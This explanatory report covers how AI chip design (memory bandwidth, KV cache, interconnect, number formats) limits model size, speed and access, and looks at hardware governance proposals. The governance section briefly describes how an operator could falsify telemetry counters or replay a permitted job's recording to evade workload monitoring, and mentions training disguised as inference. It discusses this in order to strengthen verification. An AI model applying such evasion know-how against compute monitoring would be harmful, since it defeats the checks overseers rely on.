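# How chip design limits what AI models can do and who can run them

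## What an AI chip does and where its limits come from

An AI chip is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), whose market the American firm NVIDIA leads, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designs. Large AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, are trained and run on such chips, often on thousands at once. The hardware therefore limits how big a model can be, how long a text it can take in and how fast it answers, and it affects what each answer costs. Only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips, so a government or a manufacturer can also use access to them to decide who gets to run a model.

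A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Training passes a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights little by little. Inference uses the finished weights to answer a user. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) points out that training takes weeks while a user expects a reply within seconds, so the two put quite different strains on the same chip.

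### The parts

An AI chip is built around its arithmetic units. A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers, x, and nearly all its work is multiplying these lists by tables of weights, w. To get each output, y_j = Σ_i x_i·w_ij, the chip multiplies every number in the list by the matching weight in one column of the table and adds up the products. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how a TPU does this with a grid of 128 by 128 small cells, each holding a weight. As the token's numbers stream through the grid, each cell multiplies the number it receives by its weight, adds the product to the sum from the cell above, and passes the total down. NVIDIA calls its matrix units tensor cores, and its Rubin GPU, which went into production in 2026, has 896 of them.

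The arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them, so the rest of the chip is largely a system for delivering numbers. The closest memory is on the chip itself. On a TPU, it feeds the multiplying grid about 22 times as fast as the next closest memory, but it is far too small for a large model. Two chip firms, Cerebras and Groq, once tried to use only on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew it and both firms later had to add external memory.

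That next memory out is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. It holds the weights while a model runs. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of it. NVIDIA's July 2026 architecture description lists a bandwidth of up to 22 terabytes a second, but the company's product page now lists 19.2, so the earlier figure is best treated as a design target.

Chips exchange data through links called the interconnect, which lets them work as one machine. NVIDIA connects 72 Rubin GPUs in a rack so that each can reach any other directly, at 3 terabytes a second per GPU on the current specification, roughly a sixth of its memory bandwidth. Google wires each TPU to its four or six nearest neighbours, which is cheaper and scales to thousands of chips, though data may need several hops to arrive. The connection to the ordinary processor that hosts the chips is slower still. On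 one older TPU, it carries about a hundredth as much data per second as the high-bandwidth memory.

AI chips turn the electricity they use into heat, which liquid carries out of the racks. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment. Power demand jumps up and down as the chips switch between heavy arithmetic and waiting, so the power supplies store some energy to cover the peaks. NVIDIA says this lowers 50-millisecond peaks by about a fifth.

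The last parts of the chip do no arithmetic for the model. Firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, runs on its own small processors, next to circuits that guard secret keys. NVIDIA publishes little about them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the arrangement for the H100, an earlier NVIDIA GPU, from intercepted traffic between the company's software and the chip, checked against patents. A security processor starts early and checks NVIDIA's digital signature on the firmware. The firmware starts only after this check, on a separate management processor that controls the rest of the GPU. NVIDIA also has a unique key burned into each chip during manufacture, and only one security circuit can read it. The chip uses such built-in keys to derive the signature for an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the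 software it runs. It remains uncertain which circuit produces the statement, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different ones.

### One token's path

When a user types a question, software on the host processor splits it into tokens, converts each token to a number and sends the numbers to the AI chip. In the first stage of inference, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. For each token, the model computes intermediate values, called keys and values, that later tokens will need, and the chip stores them in the KV cache. The cache lets the model continue a text without reprocessing the earlier tokens, and it grows with every token.

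The next phase, decode, writes the answer one token at a time. Suppose the model has just produced the token "river". To find the next token, the chip first fetches the list of numbers that stands for "river" from high-bandwidth memory. The model is a stack of similar layers, each with two steps. The attention step relates "river" to all the earlier tokens. To do this, the chip reads their stored values from the KV cache and adds the values for "river" to the cache. The feed-forward step then multiplies the result by more tables of weights, which make up most of a conventional model.

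For every multiplication, the chip copies a piece of the weight table from high-bandwidth memory to on-chip memory and from there into the arithmetic grid, then moves the result back. While the grid works on one piece, the chip fetches the next. If the model is too big for a single chip, each chip holds part of the tables, computes its part of the result and exchanges it with the others over the interconnect. This can happen several times within a layer, and each time all the chips wait for the slowest message. After the last layer, one more multiplication yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, perhaps "bank", and the process starts again from the first layer. The chip has to copy the weights from high-bandwidth memory again, because its on-chip memory is too small to keep them.

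How To Scale Your Model calculates how long one such pass takes for a model of 200 billion weights spread over 32 TPU v4 chips. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 400 gigabytes, or 12.5 gigabytes per chip. Each chip reads its memory at about 1.23 terabytes a second, so fetching the weights alone takes around 10 milliseconds. A single text can therefore grow by at most about a hundred tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic, unless the software produces more than one token per pass.

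The same calculation explains why prefill and decode behave differently. In prefill, each weight read from memory serves every token in the prompt, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, each weight serves only one token, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes the arithmetic units as sitting idle. Operators reduce this idle time by decoding many users' texts together, so that each weight read from memory serves all of them. In a worked example for the smaller TPU v5e, it takes about 270 tokens at once before arithmetic rather than memory limits the speed. But each user's text has its own KV cache, so the amount of cache data to read grows with the number of users.

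Operators often run prefill and decode on different servers and send the cache from one to the other. Training is more like prefill than decode because it also processes many tokens at once, but it adds a second pass in reverse to work out how each weight should change.

Hardware has become less well matched to decode because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. According to Ma and Patterson, the peak arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs (in the 64-bit format used for scientific computing) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening.

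### Physical limits and permission limits

The hundred tokens a second in that example are a physical limit, which comes from the hardware rather than from a rule. Physical limits make a model slower, more expensive or impossible to fit. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, occupies 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it does not fit into the 288 gigabytes of one Rubin GPU. The GPU's owner can solve this without anyone's permission by adding a second GPU or storing each weight with fewer bits. Adding memory costs money, and a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory cost about 35 percent more in 2025 than in 2023, by Ma and Patterson's figures, while ordinary memory became cheaper over a similar period. Using fewer bits may make the model less accurate.

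People build permission limits into chips so that someone can refuse a job that the chip has the memory and speed to run. The chip runs the job only with the right signature or key. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketches the most direct version. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module that checks whether the firmware is valid and up to date and, where the rules require it, whether the chip has a current licence. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar scheme, in which a chip computes only while it holds a cryptographic licence.

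These are proposals. CNAS judged that the AI chips of early 2024 had some of the necessary parts but lacked others, and that security features designed for ordinary commercial use would not stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. One permission limit is already in use, the firmware check that Gu and colleagues traced on the H100. NVIDIA signs the firmware, and the chip verifies the signature before starting it. The check covers the software that manages the chip and does not restrict which models a customer runs, but a licence would also depend on the chip accepting instructions only from the holder of a certain key.

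Physical limits can be as deliberate as permission limits. A manufacturer may make a chip slow on purpose to keep its rated performance under the threshold in an export rule. Once the chip is sold, no key can make it faster, and no one can slow it further or switch it off. With a permission limit, whoever holds the key can tighten or relax the limit, and others may gain control of it through persuasion, force or hacking. For the user, getting past a physical limit takes engineering and money, while getting past a permission limit takes the key holder's consent or a successful attack.

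Still, permission limits depend on physical ones. O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware suits enforcement because one party can physically withhold it from another, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world. A refusal has little effect if the user can easily buy an equally good chip elsewhere, or if the model is small enough to run on a laptop.

Several companies are involved before anyone runs a model on a chip. A designer such as NVIDIA draws the circuits and writes the firmware. A foundry, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates the processor, and a memory maker such as SK Hynix or Samsung supplies the stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A server builder assembles chips, links, power supplies and cooling into racks. A cloud provider installs the racks and rents time on them to users, who often never go near the machines.

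### What a chip can measure

A chip mechanism that blocks some workloads and allows others can distinguish them only by using information available on the chip. The chip's circuits can count operations and the bytes that move in and out of memory, and its sensors record power and temperature. Its security circuits hold the chip's identity and can check which firmware it has started.

These quantities do not include the meaning of a calculation. If the same model writes a summary of a cancer trial and then a fraudulent letter of the same length, the chip fetches weights from the same tables and performs the same kinds of multiplication in the same order, but with different numbers. The chip does not handle words, since software on the host processor normally turns token numbers back into text.

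A chip's physical signals can reveal some facts about the job it is running. Training produces a distinctive pattern because it includes a backward pass and regular exchanges between chips. Several proposed treaties would depend on distinguishing training from inference, but the prefill stage of inference resembles training, so no single reading can distinguish the two conclusively. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier trained to do so on more than 1,400 labelled recordings of physical signals of the kind GPUs report by default. The test jobs included training runs disguised as inference. Such a classifier produces a statistical guess, though it may be a very good one.

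Identifying a workload also depends on readings that the operator hasn't falsified. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the operator's own software reads the counters, so an operator could make up the values or replay a recording of a permitted job while running a forbidden one. Better classifiers cannot fix this, but an inspector could avoid relying on the operator's numbers by attaching a separate probe that measures electric current millions of times a second. The probe gives one detailed signal in place of the many coarser ones on the chip.

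So the hardware is fairly well suited to supporting rules such as "no more than this many operations" or "only firmware with this signature", provided that the circuits withstand tampering. But a rule such as "no help with weapons" needs a program that reads and judges the text, and the chip can at most provide evidence that this program ran unaltered.

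## How memory limits a model's size, context length and speed

Memory capacity limits how large a model can be, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it can generate text. Processing long texts uses more of both. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate these limits.

### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether a job will run out of arithmetic or of memory bandwidth first. They start from the job's arithmetic intensity, I, which is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. If the chip's peak arithmetic speed is P operations a second and its memory bandwidth is B bytes a second, its speed on that job is at most

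min(P, B × I).

Plotted against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat at I = P/B, which *XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) calls the ridge point. Memory limits the speed of jobs with lower intensity, and arithmetic limits the speed of those with higher intensity.

NVIDIA's H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, so its ridge point is about 295 operations per byte. When it decodes text for one user, it uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition. The intensity is therefore about 1 operation per byte, and the H100 can reach only about a third of one percent of its peak arithmetic speed. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, it uses each weight 1,000 times after fetching it. This raises the intensity to several hundred, which is past the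 ridge point, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

Decoding many users' texts together raises the arithmetic intensity, except in the attention step, where each user has a separate cache. Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth, so newer chips need a higher intensity to stay busy. Patel and Singh put this threshold, called the ridge point, at about 156 for NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, and about 280 for the more recent B200.

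### Fitting the weights into memory

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, they take up

671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.34 terabytes.

Holding the model takes five Rubin GPUs, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 17 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each. A server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, has 1.13 terabytes, which isn't enough. DeepSeek uses 8-bit numbers for much of the model, which roughly halves the memory needed and cuts the count to about three Rubins or nine H100s. These counts are minimums because users' caches also need memory.

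Anyone who buys GPUs for their memory also pays for their arithmetic capacity. *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report by Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), finds that arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold between NVIDIA's V100 and its GB200. But the number of operations per token, relative to the memory a model takes up, fell roughly tenfold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. Five Rubins bought to hold one model would therefore have far more arithmetic capacity than one person could use, which favours owners with many customers.

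### How fast a model can write

The earlier limit of a hundred tokens a second came from a general formula for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

A dense model uses every weight for every token, so the bytes read per token are at least the size of the model. Patel and Singh calculate this ceiling on speed for a range of chips, and the table gives some of their results in tokens per second for one user.

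| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 70 billion weights, 16-bit | 70 billion weights, 4-bit | 8 billion weights, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 4.8 | 34 | 137 | 1,200 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 8.0 | 57 | 229 | 2,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 7.37 | 53 | 211 | 1,843 |
| Flagship phone | 0.077 | does not fit | does not fit | 19 |

Real speeds are lower, because the calculation leaves out the cache, the software and any communication between chips. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 can make the model less accurate, but it raises the calculated maximum speed fourfold, about as much as memory bandwidth increased from the A100 to the B200.

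A mixture-of-experts model avoids reading most of its weights for each token. In each layer, it replaces the large feed-forward tables with many smaller sets of tables, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, counting higher-scoring experts more heavily. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025).

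The five Rubins have a combined bandwidth of 96 terabytes a second. If DeepSeek-V3 were dense, they would have to read 1.34 terabytes per token and could generate at most about 70 tokens a second. Because the model uses experts, they read only 74 gigabytes per token, which raises the limit to about 1,300 tokens a second. Reaching that limit would require each GPU to read an equal share of the chosen experts and never wait for the other GPUs.

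The reduction in bytes read shrinks as more people use the model at once. If a layer has 256 experts, as in DeepSeek-V3, and uses eight at random for each token, the chips would have to read about 87 percent of the experts at each step to serve 64 users. This is workable for a provider because the reading is shared across all 64 users. A person running the model alone gets the full reduction but still needs 1.34 terabytes of memory, nearly all of it idle at any moment. Dhingra, Pal and colleagues (2026) report in *ThAME* that experts often make up more than 90 percent of such a model's weights. They add that a layer has to wait for the slowest expert it uses, so one overloaded expert can delay a whole batch.

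In mixture-of-experts models, memory bandwidth can limit even prefill. Each expert processes only some of the prompt's tokens, so its weights are used for fewer tokens each time they are loaded. Li and colleagues find that sparser models have pushed some prefill work below the ridge point, where speed depends on memory bandwidth rather than compute.

### What a long text costs

For most current attention designs, the size of the KV cache follows from the model's layout:

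bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs side by side, and the head size is how many numbers make up its key. Llama 3 70B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, is far from the current frontier, but its layout is public. It has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. The keys and values for a text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, take 42.9 gigabytes.

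This model's weights take up 140 of the 192 gigabytes of memory on a B200 GPU. One novel-length text fits beside the weights and leaves about 9 gigabytes free, which is too little for a second. The same GPU could instead hold 38 texts of 4,096 tokens each, so a provider that accepts a very long document gives up room for dozens of short conversations.

The long text also slows responses for the user who submitted it. For every new token, the chip has to read the cache as well as the weights, which raises the total from 140 gigabytes to 183 and lowers the B200's ceiling from 57 tokens a second to about 44. Prefill becomes slower too, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

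### How much faster memory could help

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate how fast decode could become with better hardware. They work at NVIDIA Research and call their model LIMINAL. It estimates the time for one decode step as

max(arithmetic time, memory time) + waiting time.

Memory time is the size of the weights and caches divided by the combined bandwidth of all the chips. Waiting time is mostly the time chips spend combining their partial results. LIMINAL assumes they do this three times per layer, and that it takes 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips but 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16. It also assumes that chips always fetch data in time and that software adds no delay, so its results are upper limits on speed.

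The study compares five hypothetical chips, starting with one modelled on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

| Memory design | Capacity per chip | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 generation | 96 GB | 4 |
| High-bandwidth memory, next generation | 192 GB | 18 |
| Memory stacked directly on the processor | 36 GB | 30 |
| On-chip memory only | 0.5 GB | 117 |
| On-chip memory on a very large chip | 11 GB | 2,250 |

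Llama 3 405B, a dense model, reaches at most 86 tokens a second for one user on eight of the baseline chips, and 776 on 128 chips. Speed rises only nine times with 16 times the hardware, mostly because the chips have to wait for data from each other. Each of the model's 126 layers requires three exchanges between chips, at 1.5 microseconds each. Together, these exchanges take 0.57 of the roughly 1.3 milliseconds spent on each token. Even with infinitely fast memory, this delay would keep the model below 1,800 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues conclude that much faster memory helps little unless the links between chips also improve.

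With both, they expect large models to reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second on texts of 128,000 tokens. Reaching 10,000 tokens a second would require smaller models, shorter texts or a way to produce several tokens in parallel.

The study also quantifies the trade-off between each user's speed and total output. On 128 baseline chips, Llama 3 70B can generate 2,059 tokens a second for a single user. If the operator adds users until each gets 1,913 tokens a second, the system produces nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. Long texts remove much of this gain. Eight baseline chips can produce a total of 48,000 tokens a second when every text is 4,000 tokens long, but only 1,500 at 128,000 tokens, because so few caches fit in memory.

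LIMINAL calculates a maximum of only 52 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V3 on eight baseline chips, which is about the result you get if you assume the chips read all 671 billion weights at every step. That assumption is reasonable for a busy server, where users' requests together use most of the model's experts. A lone user needs only 37 billion weights per token, so the maximum speed for that user should be many times higher.

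Davies and colleagues favour the kind of memory their employer's GPUs use, finding that on-chip designs are nearly ten times less cost-effective when users need only moderate speed. But their equations are simple enough for others to check, and the next-generation memory in the study is no longer hypothetical. Rubin's current bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second is slightly higher than the study assumed.

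### Keeping weights closer or further away

Groq built its chips around on-chip memory. Each chip has about 230 megabytes, which it can read at 80 terabytes a second, four times Rubin's bandwidth. Patel and Singh report that serving a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes about 576 chips in nine racks, because so little fits on each one. Together they hold 132 gigabytes, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU. But each user gets about 300 tokens a second, roughly ten times what an H100 delivers.

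Cerebras makes one chip out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. It has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, and much of the communication that would otherwise run between chips stays on the wafer. The same Llama model at 16 bits would still need four wafers or much slower external memory.

Large customers have paid for this speed anyway. In December 2025, NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion worth of computing from Cerebras. Patel and Singh link the OpenAI deal to reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer. Users have to wait for all of that text, so a tenfold gain in decode speed can be worth many extra racks.

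Operators who are short of memory rather than speed can move some of the weights to the host processor's ordinary memory, a technique called offloading. The slower connection to that memory then limits the speed. *DAK* (Lin, Guo and Lin, 2026) tested offloading on NVIDIA's GH200, which has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and an unusually fast link to the host, at 450 gigabytes a second. If Llama 3 70B fills the 96 gigabytes, 44 gigabytes of weights remain on the host. For each token, reading the 96 gigabytes takes about 27 milliseconds, and reading the other 44 takes 98. The model can then write about ten tokens a second at most, compared with 26 if all its weights were in the fast memory. Over an ordinary PC link at 64 gigabytes a second, reading the offloaded weights alone would take about 0.7 seconds per token.

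Earlier offloading systems copied weights from the host into the GPU's memory before using them, and the copying competed with the GPU's own reads. DAK sends the data straight to the memory inside the processor. Lin and colleagues found that DAK produced up to three times the output of other offloading systems on the GH200 and up to 1.8 times on a GPU with an ordinary link. They did not compare it with a machine that has enough fast memory for the whole model, which would outperform all of these systems.

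Microsoft's proposed FengHuang design would build offloading into the hardware. Several GPUs would share a large pool of the cheaper memory found in phones, through a new bridge chip, and fetch each table of weights just before they need it. In simulations by Li and colleagues, four GPUs with such a pool matched or beat eight H200s. If real machines did the same, operators could buy more memory without buying as much computing power. But the design depends on the bridge being nearly as fast as high-bandwidth memory.

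Another approach is to put small arithmetic units next to the memory. Samsung has built high-bandwidth memory in which these units can read data inside the stack at 4.92 terabytes a second, compared with 1.23 terabytes a second for data leaving the stack. The units suit the attention step, which reads a large cache and does little arithmetic with it, but they are too slow at arithmetic for prefill. They also take up space that could have stored data.

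Experts disagree about how much this will help, though less than it first appears. Davies and colleagues found it uncompetitive for serving large models. Patel and Singh call it the most promising near-term answer to the memory problem, but they mean memory that handles attention while a GPU does the rest. In simulation, one such pairing, AttAcc, ran a model of GPT-3's size up to 2.8 times as fast as a conventional system with the same memory capacity.

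Ma and Patterson recommend stacked memory, processing near memory, faster links and high-bandwidth flash, which uses the same kind of storage as solid-state drives. SanDisk and SK Hynix have defined a version with up to 512 gigabytes in one stack, more than all the high-bandwidth memory of a Rubin GPU. But flash takes longer to respond than other memory and wears out when chips write to it often. It could plausibly hold weights, which stay the same between updates, but is poorly suited to a cache that changes with every token. ThAME, a chip design by Dhingra and colleagues, keeps experts in a denser, flash-like memory and the cache in ordinary memory.

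### Models designed around memory

Model designers have changed the attention step mainly to make the cache smaller. In early language models, each head stored its own keys and values. Multi-query attention has all heads share one set, which saves the most memory but lowers quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention, where a few heads share each set, keeps most of the quality and has become common. Llama 2 7B, in which each head has its own set, would need a 68.7-gigabyte cache for a text of 131,072 tokens, according to Patel and Singh. The slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs 17.2 gigabytes because four heads share each set.

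DeepSeek went further and trained its model to compress the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers, so the chip stores only this list. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A novel-length text needs about 9 gigabytes, roughly a fifth of what Llama 3 70B needs, even though DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many weights.

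Other methods compress the cache of a finished model. The simplest is to store each number with fewer bits, but below about four bits the model's predictions often get worse. XQuant, a method from Tomar and colleagues, stores the input to each layer instead of the keys and values, and recalculates them whenever the chip needs them. This reduces memory traffic but takes more arithmetic, which the chip has spare capacity for during decode. A version that stores only the small changes in that input from one layer to the next shrank the cache tenfold, while raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by only 0.01.

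That result comes from models in which each attention head has its own keys and values. XQuant saves less memory when heads share them. In Llama 3 70B, a layer's input has 8,192 numbers per token, while the shared keys and values have only 2,048, so storing the input instead would make the cache larger. Tomar and colleagues therefore compress the input first, and report that this reduces memory use by a factor of 6.7 for such models while raising perplexity by about 0.1. They acknowledge that the recalculation may slow down today's chips, but expect it to become worthwhile as arithmetic speed keeps growing faster than memory bandwidth. Because perplexity is an average over many tokens, it may barely change when the model loses a single detail that a user later asks about.

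Speculative decoding can produce more tokens each time the large model's weights are read, without changing the cache. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. If several predictions are correct, the large model produces several tokens from one reading of the weights. The method doesn't change the probabilities of the large model's possible outputs. The time saved depends on how often the small model's predictions are correct.

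### Who can run what

A model on a phone has to share a few gigabytes of memory with everything else running on it. Patel and Singh find that flagship phones in 2026 can run models of up to about 4 billion weights at 4 bits each, which take up 2 gigabytes. Mixture-of-experts models suit phones poorly because the phone has to store all the experts even though it uses only a few at a time.

A gaming PC can do much more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models running on a single RTX 5090, NVIDIA's best gaming GPU, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500 at the time. Its 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion 4-bit weights, and that would leave no room for a cache. DeepSeek-V3 would fill eleven such cards. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to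 particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

Open-weight models in general are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of model capabilities, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at around three months in October 2025. But these figures include models far too large for a gaming PC, which anyone may download but only people with access to a server full of AI chips can run at a useful speed. The four-month lag and the lag of 6 to 12 months come from different dates and measures, so the difference between them doesn't show how far memory holds home users back.

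Epoch AI made its estimate for gaming PCs before the price of ordinary memory rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary memory had still been getting cheaper in the years Ma and Patterson studied. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the market researcher Counterpoint, which put worldwide revenue from DRAM, the type of memory used in nearly all computers, at almost $200 billion for the third quarter. Revenue grew 369 percent from a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4 percent. The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its earlier level, although a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory may explain part of this.

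AI data centres are the main cause of rising memory prices. Manufacturers have moved their newest production lines towards server memory and high-bandwidth memory, which is a form of DRAM. This left less memory for other buyers, as Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported in January. The market researcher TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by 55 to 60 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Prices for the graphics memory in gaming cards kept rising despite weaker demand, because it competes for similar production lines.

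In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* estimated that DRAM and flash would make up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Memory accounts for nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to a May 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

TrendForce also expects the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At that price, the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin GPU would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. The memory needed to hold DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits would cost $32,000 to $59,000, excluding processors.

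Forecasters do not expect quick relief. TrendForce predicts that conventional DRAM prices will rise more slowly in each half of 2027, but its quarterly figures still add up to an increase of 8 to 31 percent over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to level off around the middle of 2027. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. Han also reports that price growth has slowed, so memory may be hard to get even when its price is rising more slowly.

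Cloud companies began securing their memory supply in late 2025, and they can spread the cost over many users. PC makers are less able to do so. Evertiq's January report mentioned lower specifications in cheap and mid-range laptops, and in October Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that makers of consumer electronics were struggling to absorb the cost. If PC makers respond by putting less memory in their machines, people will have to run smaller models at home, even if processors keep getting faster.

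## How number formats and specialised circuits shape a model's behaviour

Ideas in AI succeed partly because they suit the chips researchers already have. Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*. She argues that a research idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, even if a rival is better, and that the rival may then look like a failure. She also warns that specialised chips make unusual research increasingly expensive.

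### The transformer and its rivals

Nearly all current language models are transformers, built from the attention and feed-forward steps described earlier. Before them, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary after each. Training a recurrent network on a 1,000-token text takes 1,000 steps in a row, because each needs the result of the last. A transformer processes all 1,000 tokens together in each layer, which keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy. Patel and Singh credit this parallel processing with making training possible on a scale earlier designs never reached.

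That fits Hooker's account, but it doesn't show that recurrent networks would have won on different chips. In a transformer, each token can also draw directly on any earlier one, whereas a recurrent network must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size summary. Direct access to earlier tokens could be an advantage on any hardware. The transformer's hardware advantage is in training. When it generates text, it suits GPUs rather badly, because most of the arithmetic units sit idle and the KV cache keeps growing. Designers have since reworked attention to need less memory, and Patel and Singh see hardware as the main driver of these changes, up to DeepSeek's compressed cache.

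*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to text diffusion, a newer rival method that starts from noise or blanks and refines many tokens at once. It warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run, but gives no measurements to support this. However, existing GPUs may suit text diffusion in one respect, since refining many tokens together does more arithmetic with each weight than writing them one by one.

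Mixture-of-experts models are evidence against the strong claim that chip design determines which models developers adopt. They use memory irregularly, which suits general-purpose chips poorly, as Patel and Singh note, yet DeepSeek and others adopted them. Sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero, is better evidence that chip design influences the choice. Chips can reliably speed up a model in which two of every four weights are zero, because designers can build circuits for such a regular pattern. Irregular zeros could save more computation in theory, but current chips exploit them poorly.

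Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. With low-precision arithmetic, the influence has gone both ways. Models turned out to tolerate coarse rounding, chip makers added circuits for these calculations, and developers such as DeepSeek now design models around 8-bit numbers.

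### How rounding works

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. The 16-bit formats in AI chips work like scientific notation, with some bits for the leading digits and others for the size of the number. Four bits leave little room for this, so software usually splits a model's weights into small groups and stores a shared scale for each group.

Suppose the weights in one group range from −0.6 to 0.9. The sixteen evenly spaced values of a 4-bit format are 0.1 apart over that range, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of 0.034. With 8 bits, the values are about 0.006 apart and the same weight becomes 0.2353, an error of 0.0013. If the largest weight were 6.9 instead of 0.9, the sixteen values would have to cover a range five times as wide. They would be 0.5 apart and 0.234 would become 0.4, so one unusually large weight can make the other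 weights in the group less accurate.

Smaller groups limit this damage but need more scales. Including scales, a common format takes 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 with groups of 32.

Two widely used methods, AWQ and GPTQ, are designed to reduce the errors caused by rounding weights. AWQ protects the weights that multiply the largest activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it runs. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for errors from earlier rounding. Activations are harder to round than weights because, in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few activations are around a hundred times larger than the rest. The LLM.int8() method keeps these few at 16 bits and rounds the others to 8.

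Any chip can read 4-bit weights faster than 16-bit ones, but a chip without 4-bit circuits has to convert each weight to a longer format before multiplying, so it saves nothing on arithmetic. Multipliers for short numbers are smaller and use less energy, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers are standard on recent AI chips, according to Patel and Singh.

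### Whether quantized models refuse less

Developers usually test a model's safety at full precision, but people who run it on a laptop mostly use a 4-bit copy, often one that somebody else made. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that these copies can lose far more of their safety behaviour than of their ability. But many lose very little of either, and some refuse more requests than the original.

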